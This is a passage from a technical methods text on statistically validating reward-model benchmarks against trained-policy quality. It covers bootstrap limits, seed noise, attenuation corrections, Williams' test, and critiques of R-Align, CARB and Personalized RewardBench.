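The bootstrap can't add information that a small sample lacks. With five reward models, 9.6% of the resamples contain only two different ones. Two points always lie on a straight line, so Pearson's r is then exactly 1 or −1. In the invented example from the start, nine of the ten pairs are in the right order, so 8.6% of the resamples give a correlation of 1. The upper limit of the 95% interval is therefore 1, regardless of how the points scatter around the line. With nine reward models, fewer than one in 10,000 resamples contain only two different ones, but the interval is still rough.

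With 17 reward models, the bootstrap is useful mainly because it shows when a correlation depends on a few points. About 36% of resamples of the RewardBench 2 data, or (16/17)¹⁷, leave out model 12, and their correlation is typically near 0.2 instead of 0.7. About 3.7%, or (14/17)¹⁷, leave out all three reward models with flipped labels, and their correlation is typically near −0.7. Because a 95% interval cuts off 2.5% of the resamples at each end, which is less than 3.7%, its lower limit is well below zero, whereas Fisher's formula put it at 0.37. A histogram of the resampled correlations would show this dependence more clearly than the two limits, because it would have separate humps for resamples with and without model 12.

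If the reward models come in families, the bootstrap should resample whole families, because resampling individual reward models treats members of the same family as independent. With only three or four families, this bootstrap has the same problem as one with three or four reward models. In that case, the study should plot the families separately and report the correlation as a description of the sample, without presenting an interval as covering other families.

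## How many training runs does each reward model need?

Two policies trained on the same reward model with the same settings will score somewhat differently. This noise weakens the correlation between the metric and policy scores, so a good metric can look mediocre. Averaging several runs per reward model reduces the noise but leaves fewer runs for new reward models. It is usually better to use the runs on new reward models and repeat only a few to estimate the noise.

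### Real differences, training luck and evaluation noise

The measured outcome of run j with reward model k has four parts:

y_kj = μ + a_k + b_kj + e_kj

Here μ is the average score over all reward models, and a_k is how far the average score of policies trained on reward model k is above or below μ. The term b_kj is the random effect of the individual training run, and e_kj is the evaluation error. If a_k, b_kj and e_kj are independent, the variance of the scores is σ²_a + σ²_b + σ²_e.

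Training luck has several causes. In *WinDOM* (2026), which trains a model to locate elements on a computer screen, the random seed affects which 8,000 prompts the run uses, their order, and the responses that GRPO samples. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) points out that fixing the seed doesn't remove all randomness, because computations on GPUs can vary. With offline DPO, as in PPE, a full repeat has to include new responses from the starting policy, because repeating only the DPO step would miss the variation from sampling those responses.

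Evaluation noise comes from the choice of prompts and from the sampling of responses. For N prompts with q responses each, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) gives the variance of an average score as

(σ²_p + w/q) / N

where σ²_p is the variance of the success rate between prompts and w is the average sampling variance within a prompt. Suppose σ²_p is 0.15, w is 0.08 and N is 500. Going from one response per prompt to ten lowers the standard error only from 2.1 to 1.8 percentage points, because it does nothing about the choice of prompts. But if all policies answer the same prompts, a hard set lowers every score, and much of that error cancels when the study compares them.

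The reliability of an average over s runs is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between reward models:

R_s = σ²_a / [σ²_a + (σ²_b + σ²_e)/s]

If a single run has reliability R₁, the average of s runs has reliability sR₁/[1 + (s − 1)R₁]. A single-run reliability of 0.60 rises to 0.75 with two runs and 0.82 with three. The formula assumes that evaluation noise is independent across runs. If the evaluation contains prompts that favor one reward model's policies, averaging more runs won't remove that advantage.

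Reliability depends on which reward models are in the sample as well as on the noise. Suppose the PPO scores in the RewardBench 2 experiment have a noise standard deviation of 0.5 points. Across the 14 reward models with correct labels, the scores have a standard deviation of 2.0, so the reliability is 1 − 0.25/4.0 = 0.94. Across the nine on-policy models among them, the standard deviation is only 0.4, which is less than the assumed noise alone would produce, so these nine scores would give no evidence of real differences.

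### How noise weakens a correlation

Noise in either variable pulls the observed correlation towards zero. The psychologist Charles Spearman described this attenuation in 1904:

observed r = true r × √(R_metric × R_outcome)

The metric's noise comes mostly from its limited number of prompts and is largest on small subsets. Malik and colleagues use 160 prompts to test precise instruction following in RewardBench 2. For a reward model that scores 42% there, the standard error is √(0.42 × 0.58/160), or 3.9 points. The 21 leading models they list score between 35% and 66% on this subset, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points, so the reliability is about 0.77 if the models' errors are independent. Thirteen of them score between 35% and 47%, and the subset can hardly rank these because their standard deviation, 3.4 points, is smaller than the standard error. The overall benchmark score is more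 precise, with a standard error of about 1.2 points for a typical leading model.

If the metric's reliability is 0.77 and the outcome's is 0.60, a true correlation of 0.70 would appear as 0.70 × √(0.77 × 0.60) = 0.48. Making the metric more precise would not reduce the noise in the outcome. In the summarization data that Deutsch and colleagues studied, two human rankings of the systems, each based on a random set of about 100 documents, had a Kendall coefficient of only 0.80 to 0.85.

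The two kinds of noise also need different treatment. A team will use the benchmark with its existing prompts, so the benchmark's noise is a real weakness and the result should reflect it. Random variation in policy training isn't a flaw in the metric, and a study that ignores it will underestimate how well the metric tracks the average quality of policies trained on each reward model.

### The noise that PPE could not measure

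The Arena Scores of the nine trained policies in PPE have a standard deviation of 17.4 and a variance of 304. Their 95% intervals are 18.6 points wide on average. Dividing that width by 2 × 1.96 gives a standard error of 4.7, or an error variance of about 22. If votes were the only source of noise, the reliability would be (304 − 22)/304 = 0.93.

Frick and colleagues state that, apart from noise, the differences between their policies depend only on the reward model. Their controlled pipeline supports this, but the noise includes chance differences between training runs, which can't be measured with one run per reward model. A run-to-run standard deviation of 10 Arena points would be easy to overlook, since 10 points change the win rate against an equal opponent by only 1.4 percentage points. But it would cut the reliability to (304 − 22 − 100)/304 = 0.60, and even an unlimited number of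 votes would raise that only to 0.65.

PPE's overall accuracy has a correlation of 0.71 with the Arena Scores, but its correlation with the true quality of the policies therefore depends on how much noise the scores contain. If votes were the only noise, that correlation would be 0.71/√0.93 = 0.74. With a run deviation of 10 points as well, it would be 0.92.

### What deep reinforcement learning found

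Researchers who train agents to play games or control simulated robots met this problem earlier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same algorithm and hyperparameters, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test gave p = 0.0016. There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so this one example shows that seeds alone can produce such a difference, but not how often they do.

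In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) estimated how often a test wrongly finds a difference by repeatedly drawing two groups from 42 runs of one algorithm. With five runs per group, a bootstrap test did so about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Welch's t-test, which allows for unequal variances, was closer to 5% but still above it. Colas et al. advise against bootstrap tests with fewer than 20 runs.

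Colas and colleagues also warn that a small pilot study can underestimate the standard deviation. An estimate from five runs is slightly too low on average, and it can be much too low by chance. In one of their examples, a team whose estimate was 40% below the true value would plan 7 runs per algorithm when it needed 17. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs.

Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, where 3 to 10 runs were usual. They found that a precise estimate of an algorithm's median score took roughly 50 to 100 runs. They also criticize reporting the highest score reached during training instead of the final score, because this could change a result by more than the true difference between two algorithms. The same bias can enter a validation study that keeps the best run for each reward model if some reward models get more runs than others. If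 the noise is normally distributed, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.56 for the best of two.

### Measured variation in language models

Language model policies seem to vary less between runs, probably because training starts from a capable model and changes it only slightly. Several papers report repeated reinforcement learning runs. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) and *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) trained on mathematics, *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) on code, and *SD-Search* (2026) on answering questions with a search engine. *QLPO* (2026) trained reasoning models to give shorter answers.

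| Study | Runs per method | Outcome | Standard deviation between runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | 3 | Average of six mathematics benchmarks | 0.4–0.6 |
| *Bringing Value Models Back* | 3 | Average of six mathematics benchmarks | 0.4 |
| *QLPO* | 3 | Average of five benchmarks | 0.4–0.7 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency*, 32B model | 3 | Code problems solved | Up to 0.5 |
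| *Correctness vs Efficiency*, 7B model | 3 | Code problems solved | 0.7–1.0 |
| *SD-Search* | 5 | Average share of exact answers | 0.8 |

These figures are rough. With three runs and normally distributed noise, the 95% interval for a standard deviation extends from about half to six times the estimate. Most of the runs also used a reward for correct answers rather than a reward model's scores. Results could vary more between runs trained against a reward model if some policies learn to exploit it and others don't.

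Training runs vary more on single benchmarks than on the average over benchmarks. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, the three GRPO runs differ by 0.7 points in their benchmark average but by 2.3 points on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. Much of the 2.3-point difference may be evaluation noise. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) evaluated each of its models four times without retraining and found standard deviations of 6 to 8 points on the same competition, but less than 0.6 on the larger MATH benchmark. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), three nearly identical runs of a model that carries out computer tasks differed by about 1.6 points on familiar benchmarks and 2.0 on new ones, only slightly more than repeated evaluations of one policy did.

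How much runs vary also depends on what the study measures. *QLPO* found a standard deviation of about 12% in response length between GRPO runs, although accuracy hardly changed. This variation in length matters if voters or judges prefer longer answers. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) trained a mathematics model with GRPO on three seeds. The runs solved between 7.6% and 8.7% of competition problems on the first attempt. Given 256 attempts, they solved between 43.3% and 47.8% at least once, and the run with the lowest first-attempt score had the highest score.

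The evidence is mixed on how much results vary between seeds when training on preference pairs, the method used in PPE. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) ran DPO with five seeds and found an average gain of 0.089 in its main score, with a standard deviation of 0.010. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the gain was 9.8 to 15.2 times the standard deviation between seeds. *CaveBench* (2026) tested two methods related to DPO, SimPO and KTO, with two seeds each. Both SimPO runs scored 57.2% overall, but the KTO runs scored 47.8% and 50.3%, and they differed by 6.5 points on one group of 200 questions.

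A validation study compares trained policies with one another, so its reliability can be low even when the gain from training is large relative to the noise. In RewardBench 2, if the run deviation were 0.5, the nine good on-policy reward models would still clearly have improved on the starting policy, but noise could explain all the differences between them.

Supervised fine-tuning can also be noisy, which matters when a team compares recipes for training reward models rather than individual reward models. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned language models on standard language tasks with five seeds and found standard deviations of up to 4.3 points (a variance of 18.2). In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing only the seed produced about twice as much variation as the sampling error that researchers usually report. A team comparing recipes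 therefore needs to retrain some of the reward models as well as the policies.

### Sharing seeds

Training runs that share a seed also share some of their luck, such as an unhelpful order of prompts. *The Illusion of Diversity* trained GRPO and a new method on the same three seeds. For the smaller model, the new method led by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points, a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard deviation would have been about 0.8 if the two methods' luck had been independent.

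Sharing seeds doesn't always help. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* also compared GRPO with a new method on shared seeds. With 256 attempts per problem, the difference between their scores varied much less across seeds than it would have if the scores varied independently, but with a single attempt it varied slightly more. A validation study should still use the same seed for the first run on every reward model, because doing so requires no extra training. Any seed effect common to all the policies then shifts their scores equally and leaves the correlation unchanged.

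### More runs or more reward models?

Suppose a team has enough compute for 24 runs, the true correlation is 0.7, the metric has no noise and a single run has a reliability of 0.6. Repeating runs for each reward model raises the correlation the team can expect to observe, but leaves fewer reward models to compare. The test statistic in the table is atanh(r) × √(K − 3), which must exceed 1.96 for significance at the 5% level.

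| Reward models | Runs each | Reliability | Expected r | Expected test statistic | Chance of significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 2.8 | 79% |
| 12 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 2.1 | 56% |
| 8 | 3 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 1.7 | 39% |
| 6 | 4 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 1.3 | 27% |

Each new reward model adds a new pair of metric and outcome values, while repeating a run only makes an existing outcome estimate more precise. Greater noise narrows the advantage of new reward models but doesn't reverse it. With a single-run reliability of only 0.1, training once on each of 24 reward models would give an expected statistic of 1.0, and training twice on each of 12 would give 0.9, both too low for the study to be worth doing.

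Repeats become the better choice if adding a reward model costs much more than another run, for example because the team has to train it first. Suppose a new reward model costs as much as c policy runs, not counting the run it then needs. In a large study, two runs per reward model beat one when c is greater than about 2R₁/(1 − R₁). With a reliability R₁ of 0.6, the threshold is three runs, and with 0.3 it is just under one. Repeats are also better when the team has run out of suitable reward models, or when the only ones it could add are closely related to those it already has.

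A question about particular reward models also requires repeated training runs. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, tested whether a perfectly accurate reward model can be a worse teacher than less accurate ones. They built one that ranked every response correctly but gave almost the same score to the responses the policy was likely to produce. They then trained a policy three times with this model and three times with each of five ordinary reward models. The true reward rose much more slowly with the perfectly accurate model. Training three times with each model makes it less likely that this difference was due to chance.

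Repeated runs help less with the correlations that the same paper reports. The variance of a reward model's scores on the starting policy's responses had a Spearman correlation of 0.714 with the gain in true reward. The reported coefficients are consistent with a sample of six reward models, for which a correlation must be at least 0.89 to be significant. Training one policy on each of eighteen reward models would have taken the same number of runs and tested the correlation much better.

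### Why some runs still need repeating

If you train only one policy per reward model, you can't tell whether a low correlation comes from a poor metric or from noisy outcomes. An observed correlation of 0.4 could mean that the metric's true correlation is 0.4 and the outcomes are perfectly reliable, or that its true correlation is 0.8 and the outcomes have a reliability of 0.25.

To measure the noise, a team can train a second policy on a few reward models. If the two scores of each pair differ by d and there are m pairs, the noise variance of a single run is

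σ²_b + σ²_e = Σd² / (2m)

Suppose the scores in four pairs of training runs differ by 1.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.5 points. The squared differences sum to 4.66, and dividing by twice the number of pairs gives a variance of 0.58, or a standard deviation of 0.76. Evaluating a few of the same policies twice gives the variance from sampling noise by the same formula. Subtracting that from 0.58 leaves mostly the random variation between training runs. If this is much larger than the sampling noise, a bigger evaluation won't help much.

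The repeats should cover weak, average and strong reward models from different lineages, since the noise may differ between them. With 24 runs, a team could train on 20 reward models and repeat four of them. This lowers the expected test statistic only from 2.8 to about 2.5. Four pairs give a rough estimate of the noise, which is much better than none. The 95% interval for the noise's standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate.

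### Correcting a correlation for noise

Once a team has estimated the reliability, it may want to correct for attenuation by dividing the observed correlation by √R_outcome. This is risky in a small study, because a small error in the noise estimate can change the corrected correlation a lot. In PPE, a deviation of 10 points between runs would raise the observed correlation from 0.71 to 0.92. A deviation of 12 would lower the reliability to 0.45 and raise the correlation to 1.06, which is impossible. Three repeated runs would be too few to distinguish a deviation of 10 from one of 12.

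The estimated reliability can be negative. Among the nine good on-policy reward models in RewardBench 2, two came from the same recipe, and their policies' scores differ by 0.8 points. If we treat this pair as repeat runs, the noise variance is 0.8²/2 = 0.32, while the total variance among the nine scores is only 0.15. The estimated reliability is then 1 − 0.32/0.15, or about −1.1. One pair is far too little data to estimate reliability, and the pair's difference also includes variation from training the reward model itself.

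Correcting for noise also widens the confidence interval. For PPE's correlation of 0.71 with nine reward models, Fisher's interval runs from 0.09 to 0.93. Dividing by √0.60 widens it to 0.11 to 1.21, even before allowing for the uncertainty in the 0.60. The uncorrected correlation should therefore be the main result. A study can also report the correlation corrected for several plausible amounts of noise, as long as it labels these figures as assumptions.

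### Collapsed runs

Sometimes a policy collapses during training. How to treat such a run depends partly on whether the collapse happened by chance.

*Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) gives evidence that a collapsed training run often isn't just bad luck. The paper trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with three seeds. At each learning rate that led to a collapse, all three runs collapsed in the same batch of responses. At four lower learning rates, all three stayed stable for the full 500 steps. A new seed would not have prevented the collapses, so dropping those runs as bad luck would have been a mistake.

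This result came from one model with one training setup, and the paper varied the learning rate rather than the reward model. A validation study should therefore repeat a collapsed run with a new seed. If the second run succeeds, the collapse was partly due to chance, but two or three runs are too few to estimate the collapse rate well. One collapse in three runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere between 1% and 91%.

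If the run fails again, the cause may be the scale of the reward model's scores rather than their accuracy. Henderson and colleagues found that multiplying all rewards by a constant could greatly affect training and even stop an agent from learning. The team should check that its reward models use the same score scale before concluding that one of them is at fault. It shouldn't tune the hyperparameters only for the reward model that failed, because that policy would then come from a different pipeline from the others.

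An average can hide a failed training run. Suppose three policies trained on one reward model score 60, 60 and 40. The mean is 53, which matches none of the scores, and the median is 60, which is the same as if the third run had not failed. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores, to limit the influence of outliers. This is useful for comparing algorithms over many runs and games, but two or three runs per reward model are too few to trim, and the outlier may be the most important finding.

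The team should define a collapse before training starts, for example as a final score more than five points below the starting policy's. It should then report the number of runs and collapses for each reward model. It should also compute the correlation twice, once with the collapsed policies' actual scores and once with the starting policy's score in their place, as in the recalculation for model 12 of RewardBench 2. The team should exclude collapsed runs when estimating ordinary run-to-run noise, because one drop of 20 points would make every other difference in the study look like chance.

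## When has one metric been shown to predict better than another?

Most papers that validate a metric also claim that it predicts policy quality better than an older one. They usually support this by reporting the two correlations side by side, which doesn't show whether the difference could be due to chance. When that difference is tested in three recent papers, the claim is well supported only for CARB, a benchmark for cultural awareness. The result in *R-Align* depends on a single policy, and *Personalized RewardBench* tests too few reward models to support the claim.

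### Testing the difference between two correlations

Suppose an old metric correlates with policy quality at 0.6 and a new one at 0.8, across the same 17 reward models. The 95% Fisher intervals are 0.17 to 0.84 for the old metric and 0.52 to 0.92 for the new one. Their overlap doesn't settle whether the new metric predicts better, because both correlations use the same 17 policies. If the two metrics rate a reward model similarly, an unlucky training run with it changes both correlations by similar amounts, and part of the error cancels in the difference between them.

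A test that the statistician Evan Williams published in 1959 allows for this. Write r₁ and r₂ for the two metrics' correlations with the outcome, r̄ for their average, and r₁₂ for the correlation between the metrics themselves. Then

t = (r₁ − r₂) · √{(K − 1)(1 + r₁₂) / [2D(K − 1)/(K − 3) + r̄²(1 − r₁₂)³]}

D = 1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₁₂² + 2r₁r₂r₁₂

The p-value comes from a t distribution with K − 3 degrees of freedom. James Steiger recommended this formula in 1980 and also gave a version on Fisher's scale. For correlations of 0.8 and 0.6 across 17 reward models, the result depends heavily on r₁₂:

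| Correlation between the metrics | t | p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.28 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 1.97 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 3.13 | 0.007 |

A paper that prints only r₁ and r₂ therefore leaves out a number that the test needs. Publishing every reward model's scores supplies it.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (Bhandari, Gour and colleagues, 2020) applied this test to eight automatic metrics and 25 summarization systems. Among the 14 systems that write their own sentences, ROUGE-2 correlated significantly better with human ratings than every other metric did. Among the 11 that copy sentences from the article, no metric was significantly better than the rest.

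Williams' test assumes normally distributed data. A paired permutation test doesn't:

1. Put both metrics on the same scale, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. For each reward model, either exchange its two metric scores or leave them alone.
3. Recompute both correlations and take the difference.
4. Repeat this for every pattern of exchanges. The p-value is the share of patterns with a difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction.

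If two metrics predict equally well, it shouldn't matter which score is labeled with which metric, so a permutation test can swap the two scores within any reward model. K reward models give 2^K patterns of swaps. Swapping the scores for every model only reverses the sign of the difference in how well the metrics predict, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2^K, which is 6.3% for five reward models and 3.1% for six.

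### How many reward models a comparison needs

Showing that one metric predicts policy quality better than another usually takes more reward models than showing that a single metric predicts it at all. Suppose two metrics have true correlations of 0.8 and 0.6 with policy quality. If the metrics correlate at 0.5 with each other, a study needs roughly 70 reward models for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference, and with 17 the chance is only about one in five. If they correlate at 0.8 with each other, about 35 reward models are enough for an 80% chance.

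*Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) studied the statistical power of such comparisons for about 200 pairs of summarization metrics. Significant differences were hard to find when two metrics had similar correlations with human ratings. A larger sample helped, but the sample size appears to be the number of documents, which correspond to prompts in a reward model study. The number of systems in the news dataset stayed at 12, so those results don't show how much adding systems would help.

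In the same data, the metric with the higher overall correlation did worse on the closest pairs. Liu and colleagues sorted the 66 pairs of systems into six groups of 11 by the difference in their human scores. ROUGE-1 ordered every pair correctly in the four groups with the largest differences, but only 6 of the 11 pairs in the closest group. SummaQA, a metric that asks questions about the text, had a lower overall correlation than ROUGE-1 (0.727 against 0.788) but ordered 9 of the 11 closest pairs correctly. A difference of three pairs is too small to show that SummaQA is better at close comparisons.

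### R-Align: one policy makes the difference

*R-Align* studies generative reward models, which write a rationale before naming the better of two responses. The paper calls pairwise accuracy "label accuracy" and introduces the Fidelity Score, which also requires the rationale to match a reference rationale. Gemini-3-Pro wrote the references and judged the matches. For example, the reward model RRM-32B picks the right response in 74.7% of pairs from HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences. In 59.0% of those correct cases, its rationale doesn't match the reference, so its Fidelity Score is 74.7% × 0.41 = 30.6%.

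The researchers trained Qwen3-8B by PPO against each reward model and averaged each policy's scores on eight benchmarks. On HelpSteer3, the Fidelity Score had a correlation of 0.947 with that average, compared with 0.366 for label accuracy. The paper gives the average for six policies but not for the one trained with RRM-32B. Assuming an average of about 54.8 for that policy reproduces both correlations.

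| Reward model | Label accuracy | Fidelity Score | Policy average |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 30.6 | 54.8 (inferred) |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9 | 39.5 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on labels | 72.9 | 40.4 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on labels and rationales | 73.1 | 47.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on labels | 75.5 | 40.1 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on labels and rationales | 76.3 | 54.0 | 61.7 |

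The same value reproduces three of the paper's four coefficients on RewardBench 2 and PPE. For the fourth, the Fidelity Score on RewardBench 2, it gives 0.886, but the paper reports 0.924. The reconstruction is therefore probably correct, but not certain.

With all seven policies included, the correlation between the two metrics on HelpSteer3 is 0.263. This makes D 0.082 and Williams' t 0.581 × √(7.578/0.420) = 2.47, with four degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.07. The next table shows the results of the same test for each benchmark, with and without RRM-32B.

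| Benchmark | Policies | Fidelity Score | Label accuracy | Between metrics | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 7 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 2.47 | 0.07 |
| HelpSteer3 | 6 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| RewardBench 2 | 7 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 2.36 | 0.08 |
| RewardBench 2 | 6 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| PPE | 7 | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 3.25 | 0.03 |
| PPE | 6 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 1.30 | 0.28 |

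The Fidelity Score leads on all three benchmarks, which is mildly encouraging, but the benchmarks share the same policies, so they aren't three independent confirmations. Without RRM-32B, none of the differences is close to significant.

Even the p-value of 0.07 is too low, because the sample has an extreme point and is far from normal. The paired permutation test on the seven policies gives 0.33, because 42 of the 128 patterns of exchanges produce a difference at least as large as 0.581. The p-value is this high because almost all of the difference comes from one reward model. The difference is the sum of one term per reward model, and each term is the gap between the model's two metric scores multiplied by its policy's score, all in standard units. RRM-32B contributes 0.587, and the other six together contribute −0.005.

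Counting pairs leads to the same conclusion and doesn't require the inferred average. Among the six published policies, the Fidelity Score on HelpSteer3 orders 12 of the 15 pairs correctly and three incorrectly. Label accuracy also orders 12 correctly, with two wrong and one tied. Both metrics give their highest score to the reward model that produced the best policy.

### What the RRM-32B failure does show

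RRM-32B and the untrained Qwen3-14B have nearly the same label accuracy on all three benchmarks: 74.7% and 74.1% on HelpSteer3, 88.5% and 87.9% on RewardBench 2, and 65.1% and 65.2% on PPE. The researchers trained a policy with each reward model using the same PPO setup, and each reward model's own score rose steadily during training. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on the benchmarks, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse. If a second run gave the same result, this would be a clear case of two reward models with nearly equal label accuracy producing very different policies.

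The inferred average of 54.8 is slightly above the starting policy's 53.9, so the size of the collapse is unclear. Either the policy fell from a higher peak, or the correlation uses a different checkpoint from the one where the policy performed worst.

The failure is weaker evidence for the Fidelity Score than against label accuracy. According to *R-Align*, the researchers saw the collapse first, then read the two reward models' rationales to explain it. They found the mismatched reasons and built the metric to measure them. The hypothesis therefore came from the RRM-32B result, and so did almost all of the difference that supports it.

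The most informative reward models for comparing two metrics are those on which the metrics disagree. Two other reward models in the paper would make a fair test, but it reports no policies trained on them. RM-R1-DS-32B has a label accuracy of 73.2% and a Fidelity Score of only 36.1%, while RM-R1-Qwen-32B has 75.1% and 50.4%. If the Fidelity Score predicts policy quality, the first should produce a policy worse than any of the six published ones, and the second should produce one close to the best. The two versions of Qwen3-4B would make an even better test because their label accuracies are almost identical, at 72.8% and 72.5%, while their Fidelity Scores are 40.2% and 47.2%.

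### CARB: a large difference across 17 reward models

In the GRPO experiment by Zhang and colleagues, CARB accuracy correlated significantly with policy quality (r² above 0.6), while M-RewardBench did not (r² below 0.1).

When one correlation is significant and another is not, the difference between them may still be insignificant. Across 17 reward models, a correlation of 0.49 is significant at the 5% level and one of 0.47 is not, though they are almost the same. The gap here is much wider, since an r² of 0.6 corresponds to a correlation of 0.775 and an r² of 0.1 to at most 0.316. Williams' test also requires the correlation between the two benchmarks, which has to be estimated. The p-value would be about 0.09 if that correlation were zero and just under 0.05 if it were 0.3.

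The true value is probably higher. Zhang and colleagues separately list scores for 16 existing reward models on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese portions of both benchmarks, and the two sets of scores correlate at about 0.74. If the correlation were similar for the 17 reward models, t would be above 4 and the p-value below 0.001. The lead would then be very unlikely to be chance, although the evidence would be somewhat weaker if some of the 17 models are related.

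The result concerns cultural tasks, which CARB was designed to cover and M-RewardBench was not. It supports using a benchmark that matches the subject of the policy evaluation, but doesn't suggest that CARB would better predict, say, coding ability.

### Personalized RewardBench: six reward models and three benchmarks

*Personalized RewardBench* tests whether a reward model prefers the response that suits a particular user. The paper claims that, across six reward models, scores on this benchmark correlate significantly more strongly with policy quality than scores on two earlier personalized benchmarks. One of those was built from Chatbot Arena and the other from PRISM, a dataset of conversations with people in many countries.

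| Benchmark | Spearman, best-of-16 | Spearman, PPO | NDCG, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, personalized | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| PRISM, personalized | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.93 |

Even on the most favourable assumption, the lead over PRISM under PPO isn't significant. If the two benchmarks ranked the six reward models identically except for one swap between adjacent models, Williams' test on the ranks would give t = 1.7 and p = 0.19. Weaker agreement would give a higher p-value.

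A tiny change in accuracy could also remove half of that lead. Two Skywork reward models average 66.9% and 66.8% on the new benchmark, and swapping their ranks would lower the benchmark's Spearman correlation from 0.37 to 0.26.

The last column looks more convincing because of the unusual scale of NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain), which compares the benchmark's ranking with the policies' ranking and gives most of the weight to the top places. With six reward models and the paper's weights, a reversed ranking scores 0.50 and a random one averages 0.70, so the two older benchmarks do about as well as chance. About 0.67 of the new benchmark's 0.93 comes from putting InternLM2-7B first, which a random ranking would do one time in six. A team wants a metric to identify the best reward model, but the evidence that this one can is a single success.

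### When a metric and its outcome overlap

A high correlation can also arise because the metric and the outcome share prompts, grading criteria or a judge. In summarization research, for example, changing the human rating task reversed which of two metrics was better. When annotators compared summaries with a reference summary, as ROUGE-1 does, Liu and colleagues found that the ratings had a Kendall correlation of 0.84 with ROUGE-1 and −0.17 with Lite³Pyramid. When other ratings of the same 12 systems measured how well a summary covered the article, without the reference, the correlations were −0.21 and 0.67.

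The three reward model papers overlap to different degrees.

| Study | Prompts | Criteria | Judge or answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R-Align* | Different | Different | Gemini-3-Pro for the metric, eight external benchmarks for the outcome |
| Zhang and colleagues (CARB) | Different test sets | Cultural fit in both | GPT-4o checked the benchmark and graded the open-ended outcomes |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | The same queries | The same user rubrics | Qwen2.5-32B graded the outcome |

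The benchmark and the policy evaluation overlap most in *Personalized RewardBench*. In the benchmark, a preferred response satisfies a user's rubric and a rejected one does not. The policies then answer the same queries, and the judge grades them on the same rubrics. The two older benchmarks use different queries. Wen and colleagues found that rewriting the prompts weakened the correlation, which suggests that sharing queries with the policy evaluation gives the new benchmark an advantage over the older two.

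There may be a further connection through the judge. According to the paper's main text, Gemini-3-Flash wrote the benchmark responses, but an appendix names Qwen2.5-32B, the model that also grades the policies. The judge agreed with human annotators about the better response in 97.5% of the 2,830 benchmark pairs. But each pair contrasts a response written to satisfy the rubric with one written to avoid satisfying it, which makes them easier to judge than responses from two trained policies.

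CARB and the downstream tests use separate test sets, but GPT-4o was used in both. It helped write and translate CARB's prompts, checked the finished benchmark, and graded two of the three downstream tests for cultural relevance, faithfulness and helpfulness. The third, include-44-base, has fixed correct answers. Zhang and colleagues describe the strong correlation as holding across tasks, so GPT-4o's preferences are unlikely to explain all of it.

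*R-Align* has little overlap between metric and outcome, which is a strength of its design, but its Fidelity Score depends on one model's judgment of what makes a good reason. Gemini-3-Pro is less accurate than Qwen3-14B on the PPE pairs (62.7% against 65.2%), yet its Fidelity Score there is higher (61.6% against 41.1%). Better reasoning surely explains some of that gap, but Gemini-3-Pro is probably also agreeing with rationales that it wrote itself. A check with human annotators couldn't detect this because all 53 rationales it covered were by Qwen3-14B.

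Overlap between a metric and the outcome it predicts is appropriate if a team will deploy its policy on the same kind of prompts and judge it by the same rubrics. It is a problem when the metric and the outcome share errors. If the same judge's bias toward a certain style accounts for 20% of the variance in each, that bias alone adds 0.20 to their correlation, even if the style has nothing to do with quality. Researchers can test whether overlap explains a new metric's lead by regrading the existing policies on new prompts with a judge from another model family, which requires no further training. If the lead disappears, the overlap was responsible for it.

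### Searching over many metrics

Comparing two metrics is the simple case. Frick and colleagues compared 12 metrics over 12 domains in PPE, all against the same nine policies. A correlation of 0.77 across nine reward models has a p-value of about 0.015 if it is the only one anyone computed. Among 20 independent and useless metrics, the chance that at least one reaches 0.77 in either direction is

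1 − (1 − 0.015)²⁰ = 0.26

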